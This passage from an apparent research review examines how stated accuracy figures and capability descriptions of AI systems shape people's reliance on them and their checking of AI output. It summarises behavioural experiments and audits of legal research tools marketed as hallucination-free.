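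Before the feedback, people told that the AI was 90% or 95% accurate switched more often than people told 60% or 70% or given no figure. Switch rates differed little within each of these two groups. The stated figure accounted for 6.1% of the variation in switch rates between people before the feedback and 1.4% after it, which was still statistically significant. For agreement, the stated figure's share of the variation fell from 3.6% to 0.7%. The stated figure therefore had a modest effect at first and a small one once people had seen a score from their own session.

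Half the groups earned $0.10 for each correct final answer, up to $4 on top of a flat $1.50. The bonus had no detectable effect on switching or agreement. This is weak evidence that stakes don't matter, and Yin and colleagues warn against extending the result to doctors making life-or-death decisions. The bonus made errors more costly, but participants had no source to consult, so they could not improve their accuracy by checking more.

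The model's 80% score did not lower trust, even among people who had read that it was right 95% of the time. Agreement with the model rose in all ten groups after the feedback. Yin and colleagues suggest that people compared the model's score with their own rather than with the advertised figure. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model. People can therefore keep trusting an AI that falls short of an exaggerated claim if it still outperforms them.

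Most of these participants would also have gained by switching to the model's answer more often. When a person and an AI answer a yes-or-no question differently, exactly one of them is right, so an AI that is right more often overall is also right in more than half of their disagreements. Almost everyone in the experiment would have scored higher on the first twenty dates by always taking the model's answer. The group with the 95% figure overestimated how well the model would do on these dates, but that probably improved their decisions.

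### When the AI does much better or worse than its figure

In the second experiment, 757 people saw a stated accuracy of 60% or 90%, and the model then scored either 55% or 100% on the first twenty dates. Before people saw that score, the stated figure affected switching in both feedback groups. Afterwards, it still affected people who had seen the model score 100%, but it had no detectable effect on those who had seen it score 55% (p = 0.515 for switching).

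The third experiment, with 1,042 participants, complicates this result. It used stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, and participants saw the AI score 55%, 80% or 100% in the first half. Everyone saw the same predictions in the second half. Participants switched more often when the observed score was higher, whatever the stated figure. But the stated figure still had a substantial effect at every observed score, including 55%. Yin and colleagues suspect that the second experiment did not detect this effect because the gap between its stated accuracies, 60% and 90%, was too small. Seeing an AI perform poorly therefore weakens the influence of a claim about its accuracy but may not remove it.

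People seemed to trust the model somewhat less when it fell far short of its stated accuracy. Those who scored below 55% themselves had reason to rely more on a model that scored 55%, but those who had seen a stated accuracy of 90% did not rely on it more. In the driving study by Beggiato and Krems, people who read an overstated description also ended with the lowest trust.

These experiments probably overstate how strong a corrective experience is in ordinary use. Participants never learned which of the model's predictions were wrong, but after about twenty tasks the researchers gave them a score calculated from the true answers. A lawyer who has used a research tool twenty times gets no such score and would have to check all twenty answers to calculate one.

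Even a correct score from twenty tasks is only a rough guide to a model's long-run accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time will score 70% or lower on about one in five sets of twenty tasks. Yin and colleagues warn that people may come to distrust an accurate model because of a few early errors. An inaccurate model can also do well at first by luck, and its users may then stop looking for errors.

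### Accuracy and confidence together

Many AI systems have an overall accuracy figure and can also attach a confidence score to each answer. In principle, the confidence score is more useful to a reviewer because it can show which answers need checking. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, gave 1,224 people both numbers in the speed-dating task. They varied the stated accuracy (60% or 90%), the confidence scores (50–80% or 80–100%) and the share of answers the model got right in the first half (55% or 95%).

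Before receiving any feedback, people whose model was right on 55% of dates switched to its prediction 5.5 percentage points more often when its stated accuracy was 90% rather than 60%. Participants rated the same predictions as 7.2 points more likely to be correct when the confidence scores were high, but there was only weak evidence that they switched more often.

After the feedback, the model's observed accuracy had the largest effect on switching. Rechkemmer and Yin measured this effect at 0.75 standard deviations, a unit based on how much individuals differ from one another, compared with 0.19 for stated accuracy. Confidence had no detectable effect. As in Yin's second experiment, higher stated accuracy increased switching only when observed accuracy was high.

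A claim can thus change a user's belief about an AI's error rate without changing what the user does. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may change what they do only once their belief passes some threshold, so smaller changes in belief have no visible effect. They also note that participants may have repeated the confidence score when asked how likely the prediction was to be right. If so, their beliefs changed less than it appears.

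High confidence can also make people less likely to follow an AI. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) had 373 people judge whether written statements about events such as car accidents were true, with help from a fictitious AI. Participants followed an AI with 89% accuracy more than one with 54%. But they disagreed with the AI more often when it was more confident, especially when it judged a statement to be a lie. Loconte and colleagues attribute this partly to people overrating their own ability to spot lies, and they also discuss the negative social consequences of accusing someone.

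In that experiment, the AI with the higher stated accuracy also gave better answers, so the groups differed in answer quality as well as in the number they saw. After judging ten statements, 52 people could not identify the AI's stated accuracy from six options, and the researchers excluded them. They made up about 12% of those who had passed the previous attention check. Yin and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating the figure beside every prediction. A figure that someone read once in an announcement may have less effect than these experiments suggest, because people forget it.

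### Accurate claims can improve decisions and let more errors through

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) show how a true claim can improve decisions while weakening oversight. Their participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people did no better than chance unaided. An AI that was right 87% of the time labeled each review. Participants who saw only the AI's label were right 61.9% of the time, and those who also read that the AI was about 87% accurate were right 74.6% of the time.

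The second group accepted more of the AI's answers of both kinds. Acceptance of correct verdicts rose from 65.1% to 81.1%, and acceptance of wrong ones from 60.0% to 69.8%. So the share of the AI's errors that people caught fell from 40% to about 30%. (There were only about 200 judgments of wrong verdicts in each group, so the size of this fall is uncertain.)

Out of 100 reviews, the AI would judge 87 correctly and 13 incorrectly. Stating its accuracy led people to accept about 14 more correct verdicts and one more wrong one. This is an improvement if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, but not if accepting a wrong verdict is more than about 11 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. The change would probably be worthwhile for a hotel website, but might not be for a hospital screening for a dangerous disease.

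An exaggerated claim can help people who underuse good advice. Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* describes an experiment in which researchers inflated an AI's confidence in its answers. People then got more questions right, because the AI was better at the task than they were and they had been giving its advice too little weight. The exaggeration would have done harm if the AI had been worse at the task than they were. A developer who publishes one inflated figure for everyone cannot know which users it will help and which it will harm.

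Lai and Tan also showed some participants a false accuracy figure of 70%, 60% or 50%, although the AI was still right 87% of the time.

| What participants read about accuracy | Share of AI verdicts they followed |
|---|---|
| No figure | 64.4% |
| 50%, "correct 5 out of 10 times" | 66.8% |
| 50% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 76.9% |
| 70% | 78.6% |
| 87% (true) | 79.6% |

Stating that an AI was 50% accurate led people to follow it about ten points more often than giving no figure, even though that accuracy is no better than a coin toss on a two-way choice. Adding that the AI was right five times out of ten removed most of this effect. Lowering the stated accuracy from 87% to 50% reduced how often people followed the AI by only about five points, so the presence of a number affected participants more than its size.

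This is troubling for disclosure because a developer could publish a mediocre score in good faith and still increase reliance, if readers take any score as a sign that the product is reliable. But the result conflicts with Yin's first experiment, in which people told that the model was 60% or 70% accurate behaved much like people given no figure. One difference is that Yin's participants answered each question before seeing the model's prediction, whereas Lai and Tan's saw its verdict alongside the review. People who have not yet formed a view may be easier to sway with a number, but neither experiment tested that explanation.

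### What people assume when nobody gives a figure

People who see no accuracy figure for an AI still have an opinion about it. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, measured that opinion in an experiment with 545 people. Participants read five transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. They guessed who was honest in each transcript, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five, and half the groups learned its score before deciding whether to switch.

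People who did not see the score expected the AI to get about three in five right, whichever of the three versions they had, and they relied on all three to a similar degree.

| AI's accuracy | Switched without the score | Switched with the score | Change from people's own accuracy, without the score | Change from people's own accuracy, with the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | Down 5 points | No significant change |
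| 40% | 24% | 17% | No significant change | No significant change |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | Up about 10 points | Up about 10 points |

The worst AI did harm only when people did not know how inaccurate it was. Disclosing accuracy reduced switching to the two weaker AIs but made no detectable difference for the best one, whose score matched what people had expected. Users may therefore over-rely on a weak product when its developer publishes no accuracy figure, even if the developer has made no false claim.

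The disclosure in this experiment was unusually informative because it gave the AI's score on the same five transcripts that participants were judging. Developers can publish scores only on their own test sets, which may be easier or harder than a customer's work. Even people who knew that the AI had got four of the five wrong switched to its answer on 14% of transcripts.

Stating an AI's accuracy sometimes has no effect. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, asked 281 people to approve or reject ten loan applications with an AI's advice. One group saw only the advice, another also read that the AI was 75% accurate, and a third read that figure with an analogy. The analogies compared the AI's reliability with that of a five-day weather forecast, a Covid vaccine or the punctuality of French trains.

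The figure had no significant effect on reliance, with or without an analogy. On average, participants judged 52% of the applications correctly, but they would have scored 70% by always following the AI. Those who saw an analogy did worse than the others, at 48%. He and colleagues suggest that the analogies may have reminded people that the AI could be wrong, which made their own judgment seem safer. Some participants also distrusted weather forecasts or knew nothing about French trains. A second study with 248 people again found that analogies did not lead to appropriate reliance.

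He and colleagues think people relied on the AI too little because they overestimated their own skill at judging loans. This is plausible, given that people in a pilot study got only 43% right without help, but the experiment did not measure overestimation directly. If this explanation is right, a clearer accuracy figure will not fix underreliance, and people would need to learn how often they are wrong themselves. Yin and colleagues similarly propose having people try the task before using the AI, so that they can compare its performance with their own.

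Most of these results are consistent with people initially assuming an accuracy of roughly 60% to 75% and responding only to figures well outside that range. Yin's participants responded to 90% and 95% but not to 60% or 70%. The game-show participants responded to 20% and 40% but not to 60%, and the loan participants did not respond to 75%. Lai and Tan's result for 50% is the main exception. The range comes from narrow prediction tasks, and people may assume much higher accuracy from a current chatbot answering everyday questions. If so, advertising 95% accuracy might change little because users already believe it, while truthfully stating 80% might make them more careful.

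Judging whether a claim weakens oversight therefore requires knowing what users would have believed without it. The measured effect of an inflated figure depends on whether it is compared with an honest figure or with no figure. In the game-show experiment, giving an honest figure for the weakest AI reduced switching by about a third compared with giving none. An inflated figure of 60% would probably have led to about the same reliance as no figure, so an experiment that compared only those two conditions would have missed the harm.

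### Why switching is not the same as failing to check

These experiments are good evidence that a stated accuracy figure can change how much people rely on an AI, but weaker evidence about how much they check its answers. The speed-dating participants had no source to open or calculation to rerun, so they could compare the model's prediction only with their own guess. A switch to the AI's answer counts the same whether the participant reread the whole profile and was persuaded by the AI's answer or switched without rereading anything. A participant who stubbornly kept their first answer may not have checked the AI's answer either.

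Most of these experiments required participants to answer before seeing the AI's advice, which gave them something to check the advice against. In ordinary use, people often turn to an AI to avoid that work. If a capability claim leads a manager to read only the AI's recommendation on a loan and skip the application, this design cannot detect it, because it makes everyone read the application. It may therefore understate the effect of a claim on people who are free to skip the work.

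Switch rates also leave out cases in which the person and the AI make the same mistake, because the two agree from the start. A reviewer at work might still catch such an error by looking up the source, but a claim of 95% accuracy might persuade them not to.

Measuring people's effort comes closer to measuring oversight. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some of the recruiters recommendations from AIs of differing quality. Recruiters with a better AI spent less time on the résumés and judged applicants less accurately than recruiters with a worse one. This looks more like a failure to check than anything in the switching experiments does. However, the AIs' recommendations differed in actual quality, so the result does not show how recruiters would respond if only the claims about the AIs differed.

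A direct test would keep the AI's answers the same, vary only the stated accuracy and let people open a source before accepting each answer. Researchers could record how often people opened the source, how long they read it and how many of the AI's errors they missed. The answers would need to be passages of text and the claim would need to resemble a benchmark score, because a yes-or-no prediction with a percentage beside it poorly represents how people now encounter AI systems.

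## Experiments that change an AI's description or reputation

People usually form a view of a chatbot from its name, its maker's reputation or its ranking before working with it over many messages. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested whether that first view lasts once people use the model. They assigned each of 162 American crowdworkers one of six language models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Participants first read a page introducing the model, but for two thirds of them the page described a different model from the one they would use. Someone using GPT-3.5, for example, might read that it was GPT-5.

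The page gave the model's name, release year and knowledge cutoff, with scores from 1 to 4 for reasoning, speed and creativity. It also compared the model with others in its family. The reasoning and creativity scores came from the models' ranks on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on users' preferences, so the page resembled the claims real users see. Because the page combined a famous name with scores, the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

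The page overstated the model's abilities to 54 people by describing a stronger model, understated them to another 54, and described them accurately to another 54.

### Ratings before and after use

| Average rating before use | Oversold | Accurate | Undersold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived intelligence (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 |
| Usefulness and ease of use (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 |

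The gap in perceived intelligence between the oversold and undersold groups was 0.66 standard deviations, a fairly large effect for a single web page. The gap in expected usefulness was smaller, at 0.43.

Most of the difference in perceived intelligence between the oversold and undersold groups came from underselling. Compared with participants given accurate descriptions, oversold participants rated their model only 0.12 standard deviations higher, which was not statistically significant, while undersold participants rated theirs 0.53 lower. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect of overselling. Still, developers usually choose between an inflated description and an honest one, whereas the full difference compares inflated descriptions with understated ones.

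Participants then did three tasks with the model and rated it again. Those who had been oversold on the model lowered their ratings, those who had been undersold raised theirs, and ratings in the group with accurate descriptions fell slightly. Participants revised their ratings more when the mismatch was larger. Morabito and colleagues conclude that the gap narrowed but did not close. They do not report a significance test for the remaining gap, so its size is uncertain.

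A complete correction would have reversed the gap, because the undersold participants had used better models on average. Participants may have been unable to tell how good their model was. The scores their work received did not predict how their ratings changed, but ratings rose when participants felt the model had met their expectations and when they had become more confident of doing the tasks with it. The scores were noisy enough to hide a modest relationship, which may explain part of this contrast. The link with met expectations is unsurprising, since the two questions are close in meaning.

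Frequent chatbot users responded to the descriptions about as much as infrequent users did, although a study of this size could easily miss a difference.

### How people worked with an oversold model

In a fixed order, participants had the model generate an image resembling a target picture, draft a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny phrases from sets of letters. For B, L, M, P and F, "Book Lovers Mourn Poor Films" scored well. Each task required at least five minutes of interaction, and the best entry in each earned a $10 bonus.

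Behaviour differed most on the letters task. Oversold participants sent the most messages, wrote the shortest ones and left the least time between them. They gave more orders, such as "try again", and wrote fewer messages that built on the model's last suggestion. Their final phrases were also closer to the model's wording. On a scale where 1 means identical text, the average similarity was 0.32 for oversold participants and 0.17 for undersold ones.

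This looks like evidence that overselling makes people passive, but the groups differed in more than the description. Nobody can oversell the strongest model in a family by naming a better one, or undersell the weakest. The design therefore gave the groups different models:

| Group | Used the weakest model | Used the middle model | Used the strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 36 people | 18 people | None |
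| Accurate | 18 people | 18 people | 18 people |
| Undersold | None | 18 people | 36 people |

Singer and Jenness gave both groups of drivers the same car, so any difference had to come from the training. In Morabito and colleagues' study, participants who were told the model was better than it was may have sent short, impatient messages because it kept producing bad jokes. Morabito and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent with people repeating requests that the model was failing to meet. Their behavioural comparisons are plain group averages, which do not adjust for the model used.

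The similarity score is also flawed because it compares a participant's phrase with the model's whole message. A 25-character phrase copied exactly from a 250-character list of suggestions would score only 0.1. Users would therefore appear to copy more from a model that offers one phrase at a time than from one that offers ten. The group with accurate descriptions scored 0.149, slightly below the undersold group, so scores did not rise steadily as descriptions became more flattering either.

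The researchers also tracked 17 measures of behaviour on each task and did not correct for multiple tests. With 51 comparisons, chance would produce two or three significant results on average. The similarity result is strong enough to survive a correction, but that would not show how much of the result came from the description and how much from the model. The evidence on giving orders is weaker because an AI sorted the messages into orders and collaboration, and its labels agreed only fairly well with human annotators' labels.

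The tasks came in a fixed order, so behaviour may have diverged most on the letters task because it was the most open-ended, or because it came last and frustration had built up.

### Whether the work got worse

Overselling had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work after controlling for the model's strength (p = 0.276), whereas stronger models produced better work (p = 0.0006). The reported figures imply that oversold participants' work could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.2 standard deviations worse to nearly 0.8 better than undersold participants' work. A large loss of quality is therefore unlikely on these tasks, but a small one is possible.

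GPT-5 scored the work, and human raters scored a sample of it as a check. The raters' scores correlated with one another at only about 0.30 on average, and GPT-5's scores correlated with theirs about as strongly. People disagree about what is funny or persuasive, so a better judge might not have helped much. The scores still showed differences between models, which suggests that they would also have shown an effect of the description if it were of similar size.

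The tasks may matter more than the scoring. Morabito and colleagues point out that in advice-taking experiments, such as those on stated accuracy, accepting or rejecting the advice decides whether the answer is right. In this study, the model produced most of the work whatever the participant thought of it. An invented fact in a legal memo is more like advice-taking, because the memo is wrong unless the reader catches the error. The study's finding on quality is therefore weak evidence about oversight where errors are hidden.

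The job application was the task closest to ordinary office work, and participants changed the model's drafts very little. Similarity to the model's text was about 0.9 in both the accurate and undersold groups, and the three groups did not differ significantly. If people barely edit a draft even after reading that the model is weak, an inflated claim could not reduce editing much further. However, participants may have read the draft carefully and approved of it, and the study did not directly measure checking.

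Some of the submissions contain usable evidence about oversight. The instructions were to address the message to Dr. Rogers and sign it J. Doe, but one low-scoring entry began "Dear Hiring Manager" and ended with an unfilled placeholder for the sender's name. Checking the message once against the instructions would have caught both mistakes. Researchers could count such mistakes in messages from people who used the same model under different descriptions. That count would measure oversight far better than the tone of the messages does.

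Other research gives some reason to think that descriptions of an AI affect the work people produce with it. Morabito and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bangerl and colleagues as showing that misjudging an AI's capability changes what users produce. They also cite 2026 work by Sun and colleagues in which cues about what to expect biased people's evaluations regardless of actual quality. Checking a finished text includes evaluating it, so such a bias could affect that check even when the text is the same.

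### When a modest description leaves users happier

An AI can seem better after use to people who expected less of it. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) had 140 people plan a trip with what they believed was a chatbot. Trained human operators wrote the replies, without knowing how the bot had been described to each participant. Some participants read that the bot was modelled on a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager", and others on a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive". A control group read no comparison.

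| Average rating (1 to 5) | Low-competence description | High-competence description |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to keep using the bot | 4.25 | 3.42 |

Khadpe and colleagues use these results to compare two psychological theories. Assimilation theory predicts that people see what they expect, so praise should raise later ratings. Contrast theory predicts that people react to the gap between expectation and experience, so praise should lower them. For competence, the results fit contrast theory.

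Morabito's results suggest the opposite, since participants whose model was oversold reportedly still thought better of it at the end. The size of the mismatch between description and performance may explain the difference. A bot described as a toddler far exceeds expectations when it compares hotel packages and books flights, whereas GPT-5 labelled as GPT-3.5 is only better than expected. In a second experiment with 120 people and five descriptions, Khadpe and colleagues found that only "toddler" stood out. Intention to keep using the bot was 4.42 for the toddler and between 3.35 and 3.55 for the young student, recent graduate and trained professional. Ordinary differences in marketing may be too small to produce much contrast.

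Modest descriptions also made people less willing to try the bot. In a third experiment, 80 people read a description without using the bot. Their willingness to try it averaged 2.95 out of 5 for high-competence descriptions and 1.50 for low-competence ones. A developer therefore has a reason to exaggerate even if customers end up less satisfied, because customers must first try the product.

These results do not show that the disappointed users became more careful. The operators answered competently from a database of hotels and flights, and the study included no deliberately wrong answers for people to catch. Although opinions of the bot changed substantially, an analysis of the words used in the conversations found no significant differences between the groups, at least on a structured task where everyone had to book the same three things.

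Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, used an AI assistant that highlighted meeting requests in emails. It was right only half the time, although people in a pretest had expected about 75% accuracy. The researchers tried three ways of preparing users: a gauge showing 50% accuracy, examples of how the assistant made decisions, and a slider for making it flag more or fewer emails.

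In a first experiment with 150 people, those who saw the gauge expected accuracy to be about 12 percentage points lower than those who did not see it, but still above the 50% it displayed.

In the second experiment, 400 people handled 20 emails with the assistant's help. One version's errors were mostly missed meeting requests, and the other's were mostly highlights in emails that contained no request. Both versions were right on ten of the 20 emails, yet users rated the one that missed requests about 13 points less accurate. False highlights were easy to ignore, but when the assistant missed a request, the user had to find it and enter the meeting by hand. People seem to have judged accuracy partly by how much trouble each error caused them.

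Preparation raised acceptance only for the version that missed requests, from 4.56 to 5.23 on a seven-point scale. Acceptance here means finding the assistant helpful and being willing to use and recommend it, not agreeing with its mistakes.

This experiment comes closer to measuring oversight than the others in this section, because participants had to notice the assistant's mistakes to handle the emails correctly. Preparing participants lowered their expectations and made them more accepting of a poor assistant, but it did not significantly change how accurately or quickly they handled the emails. However, the comparison pooled three kinds of preparation, and only the gauge stated the assistant's accuracy. No participant read an inflated claim, so the experiment did not test the effect of exaggeration. The emails were also short enough that anyone who read one could spot a mistake.

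### Expectations that people bring with them

In these experiments, people expected a capable AI before they read anything about it, which makes it hard to blame a particular advertisement. In the travel study, the control group expected a usability of 2.99, close to the 3.10 expected by people who read a high-competence description. In Morabito's study, participants given an inflated description also started only slightly above those given an accurate one.

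Criticism may not change expectations much either. In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) had people identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. There was no AI, but participants read that one would adjust the pace of the task to their stress, measured through electrodes on their fingers. Half read that the system had improved earlier users' performance, and the other half read that it was unreliable and had worsened performance and raised stress.

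The 64 people in the analysis expected to do better with the AI switched on, regardless of which description they had read. Their estimates of their own score, averaged from before and after the task, were about 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. They were also very slightly more accurate (90.1% correct against 89.4%) and seven milliseconds faster when they believed the AI was on. Only 27 of them said afterwards that they had fully believed in the system, so a more convincing sham might have had a larger effect.

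Some participants had probably skimmed the negative description. In an online follow-up, Kloft and colleagues gave 95 people the negative description and required about half of them to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. Those who had to answer questions no longer expected the AI to improve their accuracy, but they still expected to be faster and to do better overall.

The content of a description also affects whether people believe it. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) told participants that a mental-health chatbot was caring, manipulative or without motives. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 people took part, half with a chatbot based on GPT-3 and half with ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s. Of those told the bot was caring, 88% believed it, compared with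 44% of those told it was manipulative.

People who read the caring description rated the bot's advice as more effective. They also wrote more positively, and the bot's replies became more positive in turn, an effect that grew as the conversation went on. A description can therefore change a chatbot's output as well as the user's opinion of it. The experiment varied the bot's supposed motives, so applying this to capability claims is speculative, but someone who expects a brilliant adviser may ask more trusting questions and get fewer replies that give them reason to doubt it. The researchers warn that similar statements could lead people to follow incorrect advice, but the reported results concern ratings and tone.

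People can hold beliefs about an AI's abilities even when there is no AI. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) recruited 369 people to solve word puzzles and analysed the results of 255. One group read that an AI would set the difficulty by monitoring their face and heart rate through a webcam. Another read that puzzles would get easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers, and a third read that the difficulty would not adapt. All three groups got the same puzzles in random order.

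People who read that the puzzles would respond to their mistakes expected to do better than the group with no adaptation, and afterwards thought they had. The webcam story had no significant effect on either rating, but it raised ratings of performance in a second experiment, in which 100 people tried both conditions. Neither experiment found a significant change in errors.

The story about mistakes is more revealing because participants could have tested it by checking whether each wrong answer was followed by an easier puzzle. Yet after 20 puzzles, they agreed more than the control group that the puzzles had adapted well to the task difficulty, by 4.30 to 3.54 on a seven-point scale. An average of 4.30 is barely above neutral, so few can have been certain, but the false claim still influenced their judgment.

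All of these experiments may understate the total effect of capability claims. They vary one description among people who have already seen years of publicity about AI. That publicity affects every group, so comparing the groups does not reveal its effect. If claims across the industry have raised everyone's starting expectations, a trial of one more claim will show little effect, even if the combined effect on checking is large. The experiments cannot show how much of the starting expectation comes from developers, and some of it surely comes from using good products.

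### Passivity or disappointment

Overselling a model could either weaken or strengthen oversight. Users who think the model is excellent may stop contributing and accept its output. Or they may notice that it falls short, think less of it and become more careful.

The evidence that overselling an AI makes users passive comes mainly from the letters task, and it is weak. The models differed, and the participants who were oversold the AI sent the most messages. Someone who asks for a joke six times has rejected five, which is hardly passive. These participants did leave the rewriting to the model, and that habit could be dangerous where a new answer looks as convincing as the last one, but a joke has no factual error to miss.

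There is stronger evidence that overstated claims disappoint users. Participants who had been promised too much lowered their ratings, and people who had expected a professional travel assistant were less keen to use it again than those who had expected it to be like a toddler. Beggiato and Krems found a similar fall in trust among drivers who had read an overstated description. Whether disappointment makes users more cautious remains unproven. A disappointed user may check more carefully, but may also give up on the product or ask it again. Kocielnik's users had an email tool that was wrong half the time, and preparing them for its flaws did not measurably improve how they handled the emails.

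The two accounts probably apply to different kinds of error. People can see for themselves that a joke is flat or that an image looks nothing like the target, so an oversold model soon disappoints them. They can't see that a regulation is invented just by reading about it. Better writing could make this problem worse, because clumsy prose used to give users an early reason to doubt a model's facts, and they lose that reason even if the facts haven't improved as much as the prose.

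## Audits of what developers claim and what their systems do

In the experiments described so far, researchers set the gap between a system's described and real performance. Buyers of AI products often cannot find out how large that gap is. False claims can lead people to skip worthwhile checks, and true claims can hide the tasks a system does badly. AI systems have improved quickly and many strong claims about them are now true, so claims that are true but misleading are probably becoming more common.

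### Legal research tools sold as "hallucination-free"

The best-known audit of AI marketing tested legal research tools in spring 2024. These tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a legal database and a language model writes an answer from the retrieved documents. Vendors presented this as a remedy for hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false information. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". Neither company published evidence for its claim.

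Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, assembled 202 legal questions and publicly registered them before the test so that they could not pick the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned law that varies between courts or had changed, 22 rested on a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. They scored every answer by hand and counted it as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the point. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

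| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | About 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | About 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | About 45% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much an error rate depends on whether it is a share of all questions or only of complete answers. A vendor could truthfully quote either figure. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about the same share of questions, but Practical Law gave far fewer complete answers, and nearly half of those were wrong or wrongly sourced.

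All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a legal database. Retrieval therefore reduced hallucinations, as claimed, but the claim that it eliminates them was false.

LexisNexis's claim was also true in a narrow sense, because it concerned the links. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it linked to a real case that a different judge had decided. A lawyer who clicked the link would have confirmed that the case existed, but would have had to read it to find the error. So a claim about links could lead lawyers to check only that a cited case exists, which it nearly always does, and to skip the reading that would catch the tool's mistakes. The audit tested only the tools, so it does not show how often lawyers did this.

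Westlaw's tool sometimes made its answers even harder to check by stating rules from overruled cases without citing the cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software generated the text first and then suppressed citations that Westlaw had flagged as bad law.

They designed the questions to be hard, so the 17% to 33% error rates don't estimate how often the tools failed in everyday work. But the marketing was wrong by a wide margin. Even if everyday questions produced errors only a fifth as often, the rate for Lexis+ AI would be about 3.4%, above the 3.125% at which the $5 check in the earlier example breaks even.

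The figures are now out of date. The journal version, *Hallucination-Free* (2025), gives the same range, but LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study does not cover LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, or Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel, which LLRX dates to August 2025.

### Newer tests of legal AI

A 2025 test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, supports some strong claims about legal AI. According to LawNext (2025), three legal research products and ChatGPT answered 210 questions with 79% to 81% accuracy, while lawyers doing the research by hand averaged 71%. The lawyers took about 23 minutes per question, and the AI products took seconds or minutes. Lawyers did better on about a third of question types, especially those involving conflicting authorities that had to be reconciled.

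The three largest legal research platforms are missing from those results. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, and vLex withdrew before publication, saying the study was not designed for enterprise tools. LexisNexis had also withdrawn from the first Vals study, telling the website Artificial Lawyer that a product upgrade had made the analysis out of date (*Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025). Even if each reason is sincere, the published scores will tend to make the market look better than it is if vendors can leave before publication.

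The missing vendors also advertise their products for legal research across several states. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) quotes Westlaw's promise to "save hours or even days" by searching all fifty states at once, and LexisNexis's claim to do in minutes what "traditionally required weeks of painstaking research". In the Vals test, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average when a question covered several states. Westlaw and Lexis may handle such questions better, but the test did not include them.

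Newer marketing claims are harder to test than "hallucination-free" was. Thomson Reuters now invites small firms to "cite with confidence" using "Fiduciary-Grade AI". *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* (Alexander, 2026) describes the company's internal benchmark, which uses hundreds of attorney-written tasks and checks whether each cited source supports the claim. That is the right thing to measure, but the article gives no error rate, though it acknowledges a "consistent and measurable gap" between systems' results on standard benchmarks and on real legal work. Elsewhere, Thomson Reuters advises buyers to rely on independent, task-based tests.

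Some lawyers still report the problem that Magesh and colleagues found. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes Westlaw and Lexis AI tools producing reasonable-sounding text that cites cases that do not support it. One interview cannot show how common the problem is, and no public test has measured it in the current products.

Researchers can test systems more freely when they build them themselves. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) evaluated eight retrieval systems on questions about European data-protection law and a French-language civil code. The best system, which used GPT-5, made at least one unsupported statement in 20% of its data-protection answers and 8% of its civil-law answers. The worst systems, built on a small open model, made at least one in nearly half of their answers.

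Das and colleagues also counted errors per statement, which gives a much more flattering number. Only 1.5% of the best system's statements about data-protection law were unsupported. But its answers contained about 18 statements each, so one answer in five still had at least one problem. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 98.5% of its tool's statements are supported, and a lawyer could easily take that to mean that 98.5% of memos need no correction. (The percentages are approximate. The paper's stricter measure counts only contradicted statements and should never be the higher of the two, yet for several systems it is.)

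Legal Research Bench, another Vals test, deals with this by giving no credit for a partly correct answer. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a Thomson Reuters model, explains that such an answer "can read as sound while omitting a critical point". Each question has 9.35 required points on average. If a tool met 95% of them and its misses fell at random, it would pass only about 62% of the questions, and its developer could announce either figure.

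### Medical devices and their clearance

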